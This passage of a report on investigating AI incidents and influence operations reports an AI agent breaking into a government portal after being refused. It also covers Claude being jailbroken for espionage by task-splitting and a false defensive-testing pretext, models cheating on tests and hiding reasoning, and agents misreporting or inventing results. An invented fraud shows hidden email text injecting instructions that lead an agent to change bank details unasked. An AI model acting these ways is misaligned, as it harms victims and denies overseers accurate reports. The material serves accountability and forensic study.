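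Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed, according to Hollingworth (2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable*). Kobie (2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI to*) quotes his complaint about the delay. OpenAI had apologized and promised an Australian task force by September 29 (The Queenslander, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*).

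Unlike with the Talarico videos, nobody disputes that an AI system carried out the Medicare breach or whose system it was. OpenAI identified its agent from its own records. It is also easier than in an election to judge what would have happened without the AI. A human analyst who was refused access during the same research task would almost certainly have looked elsewhere or requested the data. But the agent could get in only because the portal had a flaw, for which Services Australia was responsible. The agent and the flaw are therefore each a but-for cause of the whole breach.

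The extent of the breach was less clear. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created "a small test file" on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or had kept any access. According to the AI Incident Database, Australian officials described the agent as having written files, in the plural, to an internal server. The two descriptions may refer to the same act, or the officials may have found more in their own records than OpenAI found in its logs.

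*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent accessed non-public files. These could range from unpublished statistics to software settings, and the harm depends heavily on which they were. Hollingworth's headline also mentions three other government systems the agent had potentially compromised. A statement that a search "found no evidence" is only as reliable as the search, and when the email was sent, OpenAI had seen only its own side of the connection.

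### Applying the three kinds of cause

The public facts support at least one plausible cause of each kind.

| Kind of cause | What the public facts suggest | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI ran the agent without the safeguards of its public models | The same task, given to the same model with the safeguards on |
| Contextual | The agent could reach live government websites, and one of them had a flaw | The agent's exact instructions and permissions, and the portal's own records |
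| Cognitive | The agent carried on after websites had refused it access | What the agent wrote and did immediately after each refusal |

The cognitive row could describe two different failures. The agent may have mistaken the refusals for technical faults, an error of understanding that clearer error messages might help prevent. Or it may have recognized that the data was off limits and continued anyway, an error of decision-making that clearer messages would not prevent. Ezell and colleagues could not resolve the same ambiguity in their worked example, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could have leaked confidential data, because public notices described what had happened but not the model's inputs and outputs.

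Outsiders know too little to rank these causes. The missing safeguards are the most obvious difference between this agent and the ones people use every day, but OpenAI presumably ran many other agents without those safeguards that did not break into anything.

### Running the agent again

Investigators can give an agent the same task again, which nobody can do with a person. They can also change one condition and see what difference it makes. The Raine case and the 2016 election lack this counterfactual.

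In an invented example, investigators build a replica of the portal and run the agent on it 1,000 times without safeguards and 1,000 times with them. The agent breaks in 40 times without safeguards and twice with them. The relative risk is 20, so by the same formula as before, the missing safeguards account for 95 percent of the break-ins without them. A family suing over a chatbot will not have this kind of evidence about its own case.

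But rerunning an agent may not reproduce the original event. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to a different plan. Developers also update models and the software around them, and websites change. In this case, the agency had begun repairing the flaw before the public heard of it. Ezell and colleagues therefore want investigators to have the model version, settings and running environment used in the incident, including the random seeds (the starting numbers that determine the random choices).

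Even with a full record, investigators may not know all the conditions that led to an incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gathers the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents. It points out that agents combine tools, data and other agents while they run, so the circumstances of an incident "may never have existed during development or testing". Components may also run in parallel on machines whose clocks disagree, which makes the order of events uncertain. The paper distinguishes reports that let others reproduce an incident from reports that preserve evidence good enough for a court. A replica helps with reproduction but cannot replace the original log as evidence.

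Rare behavior is especially hard to reproduce. If an agent breaks into a site once in every 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing it in 1,000 reruns is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 percent, so a failure to reproduce the event is almost meaningless. Investigators would need about 30,000 reruns to have a 95 percent chance. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs, and something that happens once in a million runs will happen about a thousand times in a billion.

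Successful reruns have a limit also seen in the chatbot cases. They can establish general causation, by showing that an agent in these conditions can behave this way and how often, but not which consideration led the agent to act as it did on the morning of June 19. For that, investigators need the log of the original run, including whatever the model wrote as it worked.

### The model's own account

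Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act, and this text can be very revealing. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that wrote down a plan to cheat on a test by skipping part of it, and then did so. Because the model writes the text before it acts, the text resembles notes made at the time.

A model's written reasoning can still be wrong or incomplete, and experiments have shown that it does not always match what determined the model's answer. Training can widen the gap, because a model that developers penalize for reasoning openly about cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it. In September, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that the reasoning text of its Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehavior. The absence of incriminating reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model did not plan to misbehave,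 and it is becoming weaker.

A model's later explanations are even less reliable. Agents have given false accounts of their own actions, so an investigator should treat a model's explanation as testimony and check it against other records. The model has no recording of the computation that produced an action. When asked why it did something, it produces a plausible answer from the text available to it, and if that text leaves out part of what happened, the answer may too. For example, an agent that says it stopped at the first refusal may be describing what agents normally do rather than what it did.

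An investigator can check an agent's account against records that the model did not write. In the Medicare case, records on the portal's server could show which files the agent opened and how many it created, whatever the agent or OpenAI reported. An investigator can also test the agent's stated reason for its actions. If the agent says it continued because its instructions called for complete data, the investigator can remove that requirement and run the task again. If the break-ins continue at the same rate, the explanation was probably wrong.

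## Who gains from overstating or denying

Almost all the people and organizations that describe an incident gain something from a particular answer, so their accounts need checking as much as an AI agent's account of itself does. Few lie outright. More often, the incentive affects which figures go into a press release and which questions go unasked.

### What each party gains

| Party | If the effect was large | If it was small | If nobody knows |
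|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | New contracts | Less risk of prosecution | Freedom to claim success to their client |
| Their paymasters | A powerful image abroad | Less risk of retaliation | Deniability |
| Targets | An explanation for a defeat, or damages in court | A victory nobody can question | Grounds to go on disputing the result |
| Governments of the target country | Support for sanctions, budgets or new powers | Public trust in the election | No need to act or to admit a failure |
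| Platforms | Very little | Less regulation | No specific fault to correct |
| AI companies | Proof that their models are powerful | Less liability | No finding that a plaintiff can use |
| Security vendors | More customers | A reputation for sobriety | Demand for more monitoring |
| Researchers | Attention and grants | A surprising result to publish | A case for more data and money |
| Journalists | A bigger story | A debunking story | A story that keeps running |

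When an operation targets an election, what people want to believe about its effect depends on whether their candidate won. Clinton's supporters had a motive to believe that Russia decided the 2016 election, while Trump had a motive to treat evidence of any interference as an attack on his victory.

Platforms also have a conflict of interest. Meta sells advertising on the promise that it changes what people do, but when an influence operation buys the ads, the company has reason to argue that they changed very little. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) describes how Doppelganger, the Russian campaign best known for imitating real newspapers' websites, used Meta's advertising system to spread propaganda. Two days after the 2016 election, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on the site had influenced the result, a remark he later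 regretted. He had no study to support him, but the later research on Twitter users, which found no measurable change in votes, is compatible with what he said.

Organizations that use AI to make decisions can gain by exaggerating or minimizing its role. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) warns that institutions may deflect blame by suggesting that "the algorithm made the decision". In its main example, however, the company denies that the algorithm decided. Families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that an AI tool, nH Predict, had denied care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. The company's records could test this. If the reviewers almost never departed from the tool's recommendation, their involvement would be weak evidence that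 people made the decisions.

### What the Social Design Agency told its client

Operators have to satisfy clients who cannot see the effect of their work any better than outsiders can, which gives them a reason to overstate it. In September 2024 journalists began publishing stories based on thousands of internal files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company that ran much of Doppelganger. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a promotional video in which the project's head, Ilya Gambashidze, sits down at a computer in a hoodie marked "Russian Ideological Troops" while captions boast of 300 media outlets and 20 think tanks.

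By the agency's own count, reported in an article published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, it produced 33.9 million social media comments in the first four months of 2024. That is about 2 million a week, some 2,000 times the Internet Research Agency's output in 2016. The agency either automated nearly all of the comments (the files mention a "bot farm operator") or overcounted. Either way, the figure doesn't measure how many people read them.

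One executive wrote that opinion in the target countries was gradually turning against support for Ukraine. According to the CEPA article, this claim may have been self-serving but contains some truth. Even if the trend was real, the length and cost of the war could explain it without the agency's help.

Thomas Rid, who co-wrote the study of how investigators trace computer break-ins, got an early look at the files and discussed them on a podcast (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). In "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", an article for *Foreign Affairs*, he concluded that the propagandists were misleading the Kremlin about their success, and that anxious Western coverage had given the campaign its biggest boost. Pamment and Tsurtsumia, of Lund University, came to a similar view after studying more than 3,000 of the files. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, they found that some Western analyses had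 overestimated the campaign's impact. They also found that the agency had exploited countermeasures to strengthen its own position, presumably because Western sanctions made it look worth paying.

Neither Rid nor the Lund researchers measured what readers of the fake newspapers came to believe, so the inflated reports don't prove that the campaign had no effect. Leaked files are much better evidence of who ran an operation. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes a false story about a $3.2 million apartment. Fact-checkers had debunked the story but could not say who was behind it, and files from a later leak linked it to the Social Design Agency.

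### Being feared as a result in itself

An operation can satisfy its client by alarming its target, even if it persuades nobody. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, from gnidaproject, a newsletter by researchers who track Russian operations, describes chats and reports shared by Sofiya Zakharova, an official in Russia's Presidential Administration. The reports on two Storm-1516 campaigns, one against Armenia's prime minister and one against Zelensky, emphasize debunks and how many people saw them. So a fact-check can serve as evidence of success in Moscow. In another exchange, one of Zakharova's contacts sent her a German news article about the arrest of people suspected of blocking the exhaust pipes of several hundred cars to discredit the Greens, and added that "they're writing about us".

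Fear of foreign bots is also useful for more than persuading clients. People who believe the bots are everywhere may distrust an honest election result or dismiss a neighbor's real opinion as fake. Facebook's security staff have called deliberate attempts to cause this distrust "perception hacking". On November 7, 2022, the day before the US midterms, Prigozhin announced that "we" had interfered in American elections and would continue to. A confession is usually strong evidence because it harms the person who makes it, but Prigozhin had little to lose because the United States had already indicted and sanctioned him. Voters also had no time to check his claim.

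Exposing an influence operation can help it, but keeping quiet leaves its targets uninformed. Researchers can reduce the benefit to the operator by stating how far the material spread. Ben Nimmo, who has investigated influence operations for Graphika, Meta and OpenAI, proposed a "Breakout Scale" in 2020 that rates operations from one to six, mostly by how far their content travels beyond the accounts that posted it. An operation reaches category six if it triggers a policy response, so a government can raise an operation's rating by overreacting to it.

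### The bots that went quiet

In October 2026 the exaggeration came mostly from Russia's opponents. Between October 7 and 11, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, the Russian search and technology company. Posts on X claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian-run accounts among supporters of Trump, Reform UK and the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views, according to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*. Zelensky endorsed the claim (Allnutt, *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*). Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections (Vivdych 2026, *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers*).

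The main evidence was a genuine chart from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, showing that automated traffic from Yandex's network fell to 0.4 percent of its recent peak on October 11. Most of that traffic comes from Yandex's search crawler, a program that visits web pages to index them and stops when its data center stops running. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, blames the misreading on wishful thinking and on confusion over the word "bot", which covers both crawlers and fake accounts that imitate people. One version of the chart, with 674,000 views, had the Reform UK logo beside it, though the data had nothing to do with the party.

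Other charts purportedly did show social media activity. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared one in which activity around the AfD fell by 30 percent and then by 56 percent. It named neither a platform nor a source. According to i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026), researchers found that some of the graphs in circulation covered an unfinished day. A chart downloaded at noon includes only about half of that day's posts, so activity appears to collapse.

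Graphika found that AfD-related accounts published 40,365 posts on Sunday, October 11, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 of the Sunday before. Over the previous 11 weeks the Sunday count had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent, so a 4 percent drop is unremarkable. None of the communities in the viral posts had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters.

Ordinary variation of that size makes a false alarm almost certain when many people are looking, and the chart that shows the drop is the one that spreads. If 30 people each check a different topic, and each topic has a 10 percent chance of a sharp drop on any given day, the chance that at least one of them finds a drop is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent.

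The narrower claim, that the strikes briefly disrupted some Russian networks, has more support. Graphika saw its clearest declines in Russian-speaking spaces. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, studied suspicious Facebook and Telegram accounts across 26 topics in the Ukrainian part of the internet. According to Texty's *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу* (2026), it found that their posts fell by 83.6 percent on October 8 and by 42.6 percent on October 12, after strikes that halted two of the data centers. There was no such drop after the third was partly damaged on October 9. *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that another Ukrainian group, CAT-UA, saw pro-Kremlin messages fall on three of five topics on the days the two centers stopped.

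The first drop is too large to dismiss as noise, but the center's study covered only seven days, two of them before that drop, so it cannot show how much these accounts' posting normally varies. The number of posts was also back above its October 7 level by October 10 or 11. An outage at Yandex could have kept ordinary Russians offline along with the bots. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* that LetsData, a Ukrainian company that monitors disinformation, found that Russia-linked networks had kept their usual weekly rhythm. At most, the evidence supports a dip of a few days in some networks aimed at Ukraine.

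Many people gained from the larger claim. It gave Ukraine an extra justification for the strikes, and it let opponents of the AfD and Trump believe that much of the other side wasn't real. It also made Moscow look powerful by crediting it with an army of bots in every Western party. Graphika had an interest too, since it sells this kind of monitoring and its article invites readers to book a demonstration, but it published its figures and baseline. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, notes that much of the apparent confirmation consisted of people saying that social media felt more pleasant, and that researchers' shrinking access to platform data makes such claims harder to check.

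### Anthropic's espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The company attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said the operators had told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign.

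Security researchers objected mainly to what Anthropic had left out of its report. Such reports usually list indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers and the digital fingerprints of their files, so that other organizations can search their systems for the same intruder. Anthropic listed none, named no victims, and did not explain what tied the operators to the Chinese state. Martin Zugec, of the security company Bitdefender, told the BBC that the claims were bold and speculative and came without verifiable evidence. Other researchers, who found that Claude often failed at ordinary tasks, doubted that it could have worked so well for attackers. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which had described thousands of requests per second when the true rate was often several per second.

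The critics also questioned Anthropic's motives, because its report presented Claude as formidable and recommended AI for defense, which Anthropic sells. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were scaring the public with dubious studies. Meta published open-weight models, so LeCun also had a stake in the debate.

Anthropic has good answers to some of this. The attackers relied mostly on widely available tools, so those tools' fingerprints would not have identified anyone. Victims of espionage seldom want publicity, and the company said it had notified them and the authorities. It also admitted that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The Medicare breach doesn't confirm what Claude did in 2025, but it makes the doubts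 about capability much harder to sustain.

The strength of the evidence differs for each part of the claim. Anthropic could read what Claude had done in its own records, so AI involvement is hard to doubt. For the link to China, the public has only the company's stated confidence level. The 80 to 90 percent figure is the weakest part because it depends on what counts as a unit of work. For decades, hackers have used scripts to scan networks, so counting actions would make many old break-ins look 90 percent automated too. Even an accurate figure would not show how many of the same organizations the group could have broken into with its earlier methods.

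### Calling real evidence fake

People who know that convincing fakes exist may disbelieve a genuine recording. This gives the guilty an advantage, which the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". In September 2025 reporters asked Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag from an upstairs window of the White House. He said it was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already said it showed maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

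Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested such denials in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in the *American Political Science Review*. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, and the researchers varied how the politician supposedly responded. Falsely calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician compared with staying silent or apologizing. This held across party lines, whether the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true anymore or accused opponents of a smear. The denials helped against written reports but had little effect when participants saw video.

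The result for video may not last. The researchers ran the experiments before anyone with a phone could generate a realistic video of a politician from scratch, and viewers may now be more willing to believe that a video is fake. The experiments also measured support right after one denial, without the days of argument and fact-checking that follow a real scandal.

A politician's claim that a video is fake should carry very little weight, because innocent and guilty politicians both make it. Suppose the odds that a video is real are 9 to 1, and that an innocent politician would always call it fake, while a guilty one would do so 80 percent of the time. The denial reduces the odds to 7.2 to 1, so the chance that the video is real falls only from 90 to 88 percent. Zyon Lewis's denial of the Talarico videos was much stronger evidence, because he would have had little reason to disown the accusation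 the next day if he had really made it.

### Official silence

A government can leave a claim in doubt by not commenting. In October 2024 a video appeared to show someone tearing up ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Within a day or so the FBI, the office of the director of national intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency jointly announced that Russians had made it. In 2026 Shalev found no such announcement about the Talarico videos before election day.

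The Trump administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and cut back the intelligence center that coordinated findings on it. Three weeks before the midterms, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that sources saw cooperation weakening between the federal government and its state and industry partners. The administration's defenders say the earlier system encouraged platforms to suppress Americans' lawful opinions.

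Officials may also keep quiet because they found nothing, or for other reasons. In 2016 the Obama administration hesitated to name Russia partly because it feared that an announcement would look like an attempt to influence the vote. Silence is therefore informative only if the agency would normally have spoken. In 2024 a week without comment on a widely shared fake would have been some evidence that the agencies saw no foreign involvement, but after the cuts the same silence is hardly evidence at all.

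Delay can benefit an institution in a similar way, whatever the motive. Romania's president has repeatedly postponed his report on the annulled election, and OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already documented.

### When an interested party is right

Interested parties often hold the best evidence, and they are often right. Researchers could study the Internet Research Agency's tweets only because Twitter had identified the accounts. Ukraine has a strong motive to blame Russia, but its analysts have also followed Russian networks more closely than almost anyone. Ignoring them because their country is at war would benefit the Kremlin. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but it is not evidence that the claim is false.

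So it is more useful to ask whether others could find out that a claim is wrong. The Yandex posts, Graphika's reply and Anthropic's report differ a good deal on this.

| Question | Viral Yandex posts | Graphika's check | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence measure the thing claimed? | No, mostly crawler traffic | Yes, posts and active accounts in the named communities | Yes for Claude's actions; the public cannot see the link to China |
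| Is there a fair comparison? | No, some charts covered part of a day | Yes, the same weekday over the previous weeks | No comparison with the group's work without AI |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | The Cloudflare chart is public, but some others named no source | In part, since the Reddit counts are public and Graphika's community maps are not | No |
| Does it include awkward facts? | No | Yes, declines in Russian-speaking spaces | Yes, Claude's invented results |

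A company's admission can also promote its product. Anthropic's statement that Claude did most of the work in an espionage campaign made its safeguards look weak but its product look capable. The company's admission that Claude invented results is more convincing because it makes neither look good.

Someone may still be able to check a claim that outsiders cannot reproduce. The organizations the hackers attacked have their own server records, and any of them could use those records to confirm or contradict part of Anthropic's account without seeing the prompts.

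## What records exist and what would have to be kept

The organizations that hackers attacked with Claude in 2025 can check Anthropic's account of the attacks only if they kept their server records from that time. Investigators of other incidents similarly need saved prompts, account details and feeds. Companies delete much of this on a schedule, often within a month, and some of what an investigator would need is never recorded.

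### Who keeps what

An activity log is a time-stamped record of an AI system's inputs, outputs, tool calls and settings. When an agent does a job, several companies usually hold parts of its log. OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* give the companies' data retention rules for businesses that build on their models.

| Holder | Record | How long the holder keeps it |
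|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts, replies and the results of automated safety checks | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Prompts and replies | Up to 30 days, or 2 years if a safety classifier flags them |
| Business that built the product | Whatever it decides to log | Its own choice |
| Tools the agent used, such as a mail server | Requests, results and errors | Each owner's choice |
| Social media platform | Accounts, posts and views | Mostly the platform's choice |

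Both AI companies keep records longer where the law requires it, and OpenAI stores the sessions of agents that run on its own servers until the customer deletes them. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' scores for up to seven years, so it could still know that a classifier had flagged a conversation after it no longer had a record of what was said.

Thirty days is short compared with the time many incidents take to surface. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare breach within 54 days, and it could look back that far because the agent was its own. If a customer's agent had done the same without setting off a safety check, OpenAI might have deleted the prompts by then.

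### When the provider keeps nothing

Some business customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the AI company stores neither prompts nor replies after processing them. Cloud companies that resell access to models offer something similar. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has a setting under which it writes no request or reply to permanent storage and shares none with the model's developer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic's zero data retention contracts do not cover agents that it hosts, whose transcripts persist until the customer deletes them. But a business that writes its own agent software and calls the model for each step under such a contract can leave the provider with no transcript.

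In 2026 the two companies tried to limit this, and their customers resisted. Anthropic required businesses that wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days' data retention (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). It dropped the requirement on September 2, with the next versions of both models, after customers objected that they could not use the models with sensitive information (Willing, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, 2026).

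OpenAI's alternative leaves the text with the customer. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that scans related conversations automatically and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of any alert. The customer can then investigate and choose whether to share the content. This works well if the customer is the victim, for example of a fraud committed through its own agent, but badly if the customer or one of its users is the culprit. OpenAI could expose the Burke Institute campaign because its staff could read the prompts. An alert reading "influence operation, high severity" would not have led them to the posts. OpenAI vets customers before granting zero retention, which should keep out most covert operators, but it relies on those customers to police their own users.

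Open-weight models leave a wider gap because no provider sees their use. The remaining evidence is in the records of the tools an agent connected to and the platforms where its output appeared.

### A log that investigators could use

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store the inputs and outputs of every component by default, including the filters and the code that connects a model to its tools. Pustozerova and colleagues would also store everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory, because an attacker can plant an instruction there that takes effect much later. They would also record whom the agent was acting for at each step. The table shows which of the four claims each field supports.

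| Field | What to keep | Claims it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, settings and random seeds | AI involvement; AI's contribution, because investigators can rerun the task |
| System prompt | The standing instructions in force at the time | AI's contribution, by showing whether the developer's or the business's instructions invited the harm |
| Inputs | The user's requests, web pages, emails and memory the model read | Actor attribution, from what someone asked for or planted |
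| Outputs | Every reply, including drafts that a filter blocked | AI involvement, by matching; the start of any effect |
| Reasoning text | What the model wrote before acting | AI's contribution, as a lead to test |
| Tool calls | Each request, its result, and the state of the tool before and after | AI involvement; direct effects, such as a deleted file |
| Permissions | What the agent could do, and whose login it used | Actor attribution; AI's contribution, by showing what limits would have stopped it |
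| Account identifiers | A stable code for the user and the session | Actor attribution |
| Time stamps | Time of each event, and the clock that supplied it | All four, by putting events in order |

Some log entries can't be understood on their own. An agent that controls a browser may log only that it clicked at a certain point on a page. Investigators need to know that the button there was labeled "approve", but the page may have changed by the time they look.

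The log covers only effects the agent caused directly. It records that an agent deleted a file, but not whether a voter believed a post or what a teenager did after closing the chat window.

### An invented payment fraud

Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and one payment of €9,400 goes to a stranger. The log shows the following.

| Time | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
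| 09:00:00 | Model version | Model M, build 31, with its settings and seed |
| 09:00:00 | System prompt | Tells the agent to pay approved invoices and to ask a person before changing bank details |
| 09:02:11 | Input, account A-17 | A clerk asks the agent to clear the week's invoices |
| 09:02:40 | Tool call, mailbox | Returns an email that seems to come from a supplier. A line in white text, invisible on screen, gives new bank details and says the finance director has approved them |
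| 09:02:47 | Reasoning text | Notes that someone has already given approval |
| 09:02:51 | Tool call, accounts | Changes the supplier's bank details, using the clerk's login |
| 09:03:05 | Tool call, bank | Pays €9,400, with a bank reference |
| 09:03:09 | Output | Reports that it has paid the invoices and mentions no other change |

The accounting software's records show only that A-17 changed the bank details, which would make the clerk look guilty. The agent's log establishes that AI was involved, because it shows that the clerk typed one sentence and the agent did the rest.

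This evidence is only a first step in identifying who was behind the fraud. It leads to an email and a bank account, so investigators would need the mail server's record of the sender and the bank's record of the account holder. It also makes the clerk a much less likely suspect, though an insider could have planted the email.

The effect is a loss of €9,400, less whatever the bank recovers. AI's contribution is harder to estimate, because the same fraudster could have sent an ordinary fake letter to a human clerk. Investigators rerun the task 200 times with the same model version and settings, and the agent pays the stranger 130 times (65 percent). It never does so when they remove the white line. Suppose that 3 percent of such letters succeed in firms where people pay the bills. The expected loss is then €6,110 with the agent (0.65 × €9,400) and €282 without it (0.03 × €9,400), so AI contributed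 about 95 percent of the expected loss. Investigators can get the conditions for the reruns from the log, but they need other firms' records for the 3 percent.

If the company had kept only the clerk's request and the agent's reply, anyone reading the log would have wrongly concluded that the agent had done a routine job correctly.

If the supplier complains about the unpaid invoice 45 days later, a provider that keeps records for only 30 days will have deleted its copy, and the case will depend on what the wholesaler kept.

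### Showing that nobody altered the log

The wholesaler might want to delete the line about its clerk's login, or the agent's maker might want to change the system prompt afterward. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it.

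In a simplified version, each entry is a number. Each new fingerprint is the previous one multiplied by 7, plus the new entry, with only the last two digits kept.

| Entry | Its number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes entry 2 to 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 39 | 88 |

Anyone who holds the final fingerprint, 39, can recompute the chain and see that the altered log does not match. The toy rule has only 100 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find a change that still ends in 39. The functions in real use have so many possible fingerprints that nobody knows how to find such a change.

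The company that owns the log could still alter an entry and recompute the whole chain, so it has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a regulator or a public register. A company that does this every hour has at most an hour to rewrite the log unnoticed.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when written, or that the software recorded everything. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate its own logs, and that an attacker who knows what a company records can design an attack that leaves no trace in those records. So a separate program that the agent cannot change should write the log.

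### Matching logs from different companies

The wholesaler's case requires records from the model's provider, the accounting software, the mail server and the bank, and these systems label the same event differently. Matching the records by time is unreliable. If the accounting software handles ten changes a second for all its customers, and its clock may be up to two seconds ahead of or behind the agent's, about 40 changes could be the one the agent made.

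A shared identifier lets investigators match different companies' records without guessing. The agent's software creates a random code at the start of a task and sends it with every request, and each company stores the code with its own record of the request. Engineers already do this to trace faults across services that work together. In the invented case, the bank reference serves the same purpose for the payment, but only the email's text links it to the agent's session.

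The code should identify the task, not the person, because a permanent personal code would let companies combine everything they know about someone. The code helps only where software passes the request along. If a propagandist copies a chatbot's text into a post by hand, the code doesn't carry over, and investigators have to match the post's wording to the chatbot's text.

### Records that have to start before the incident

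To measure whether an influence operation changed voters' minds, researchers need surveys of the same people from before it began and from afterward. For 2016, they had the earlier surveys only by luck.

A standing panel would make this routine. Several thousand people would answer the same questions every month and consent to let researchers link their answers to what their feeds displayed. Repeated questions reduce the number of people needed. When researchers survey people once, detecting a 1-point change in vote share takes about 39,000 people in each group. Most people give nearly the same answer each time, so comparing them with their own earlier answers removes most of the noise. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, the variance of the change is

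2(1 − ρ)

times the variance of a single answer. With ρ at 0.95 that is a tenth, and 3,900 people in each group are enough.

An operation usually reaches only a small share of a panel. If it reaches 2 percent, the unexposed group is so large that it adds little noise, and about 2,000 exposed people are enough to detect a change of 1 point. But finding 2,000 exposed people takes a panel of 100,000. A panel of 4,000 would include about 80, enough to detect only changes of 5 points or more. Affordable panels can therefore detect or rule out large shifts, but they will miss many shifts that could decide a close election.

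The panel also has to run for several months before the incident. Exposed people may already have been moving toward a candidate, and only earlier answers can show whether the exposed and unexposed groups had been changing at the same rate. Similarly, a panel that recorded people's distress before they began confiding in a chatbot would help separate the chatbot's effect from the reasons they turned to it.

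Researchers also need an archive of what feeds showed, because the accounts behind an operation often become known only later. A platform could store a random one in every 10,000 views, with the user's region and the time spent. The Talarico video that drew 857,000 views in a day would appear about 86 times, enough to estimate its reach to within roughly 11 percent. More importantly, the sample would show what share of viewers were in Texas, which nobody outside X knows. A post with 2,000 views would have an 82 percent chance of not appearing. For small operations, researchers would have to rely on volunteers who save their own feeds and may not be typical users.

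The EU already requires similar records for advertisements. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must keep each ad in a public archive, along with the number of people it reached, until a year after it last ran. The archive would not include unlabeled influencer videos like those that spread in Romania, because the platform did not sell them as ads.

Researchers should fix their analysis plan before an incident, stating which outcome they will measure, whom they will compare, what counts as exposure and how large an effect would matter. They can leave a blank for the operation's accounts, which they cannot name yet. Without a plan, a team that knows who won the election can choose, even unconsciously, the comparison that gives a convenient answer. Depositing a digital fingerprint of the plan with an outsider would prove that they had written it by that date. A plan doesn't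 protect against unforeseen events. The academics in the 2020 Facebook experiments had registered theirs, but Meta changed the ranking system while the experiment was running. Platforms would therefore also have to log such changes by date.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging rule, but the rule does not apply yet. *Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems are those in sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The companies that provide these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, reports the same minimum for businesses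 that deploy the systems.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028, for products. Even then, the duties may require too little. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act names no fields for tool calls, memory or delegation, and that the six-month retention period may end before anyone notices a slow attack.

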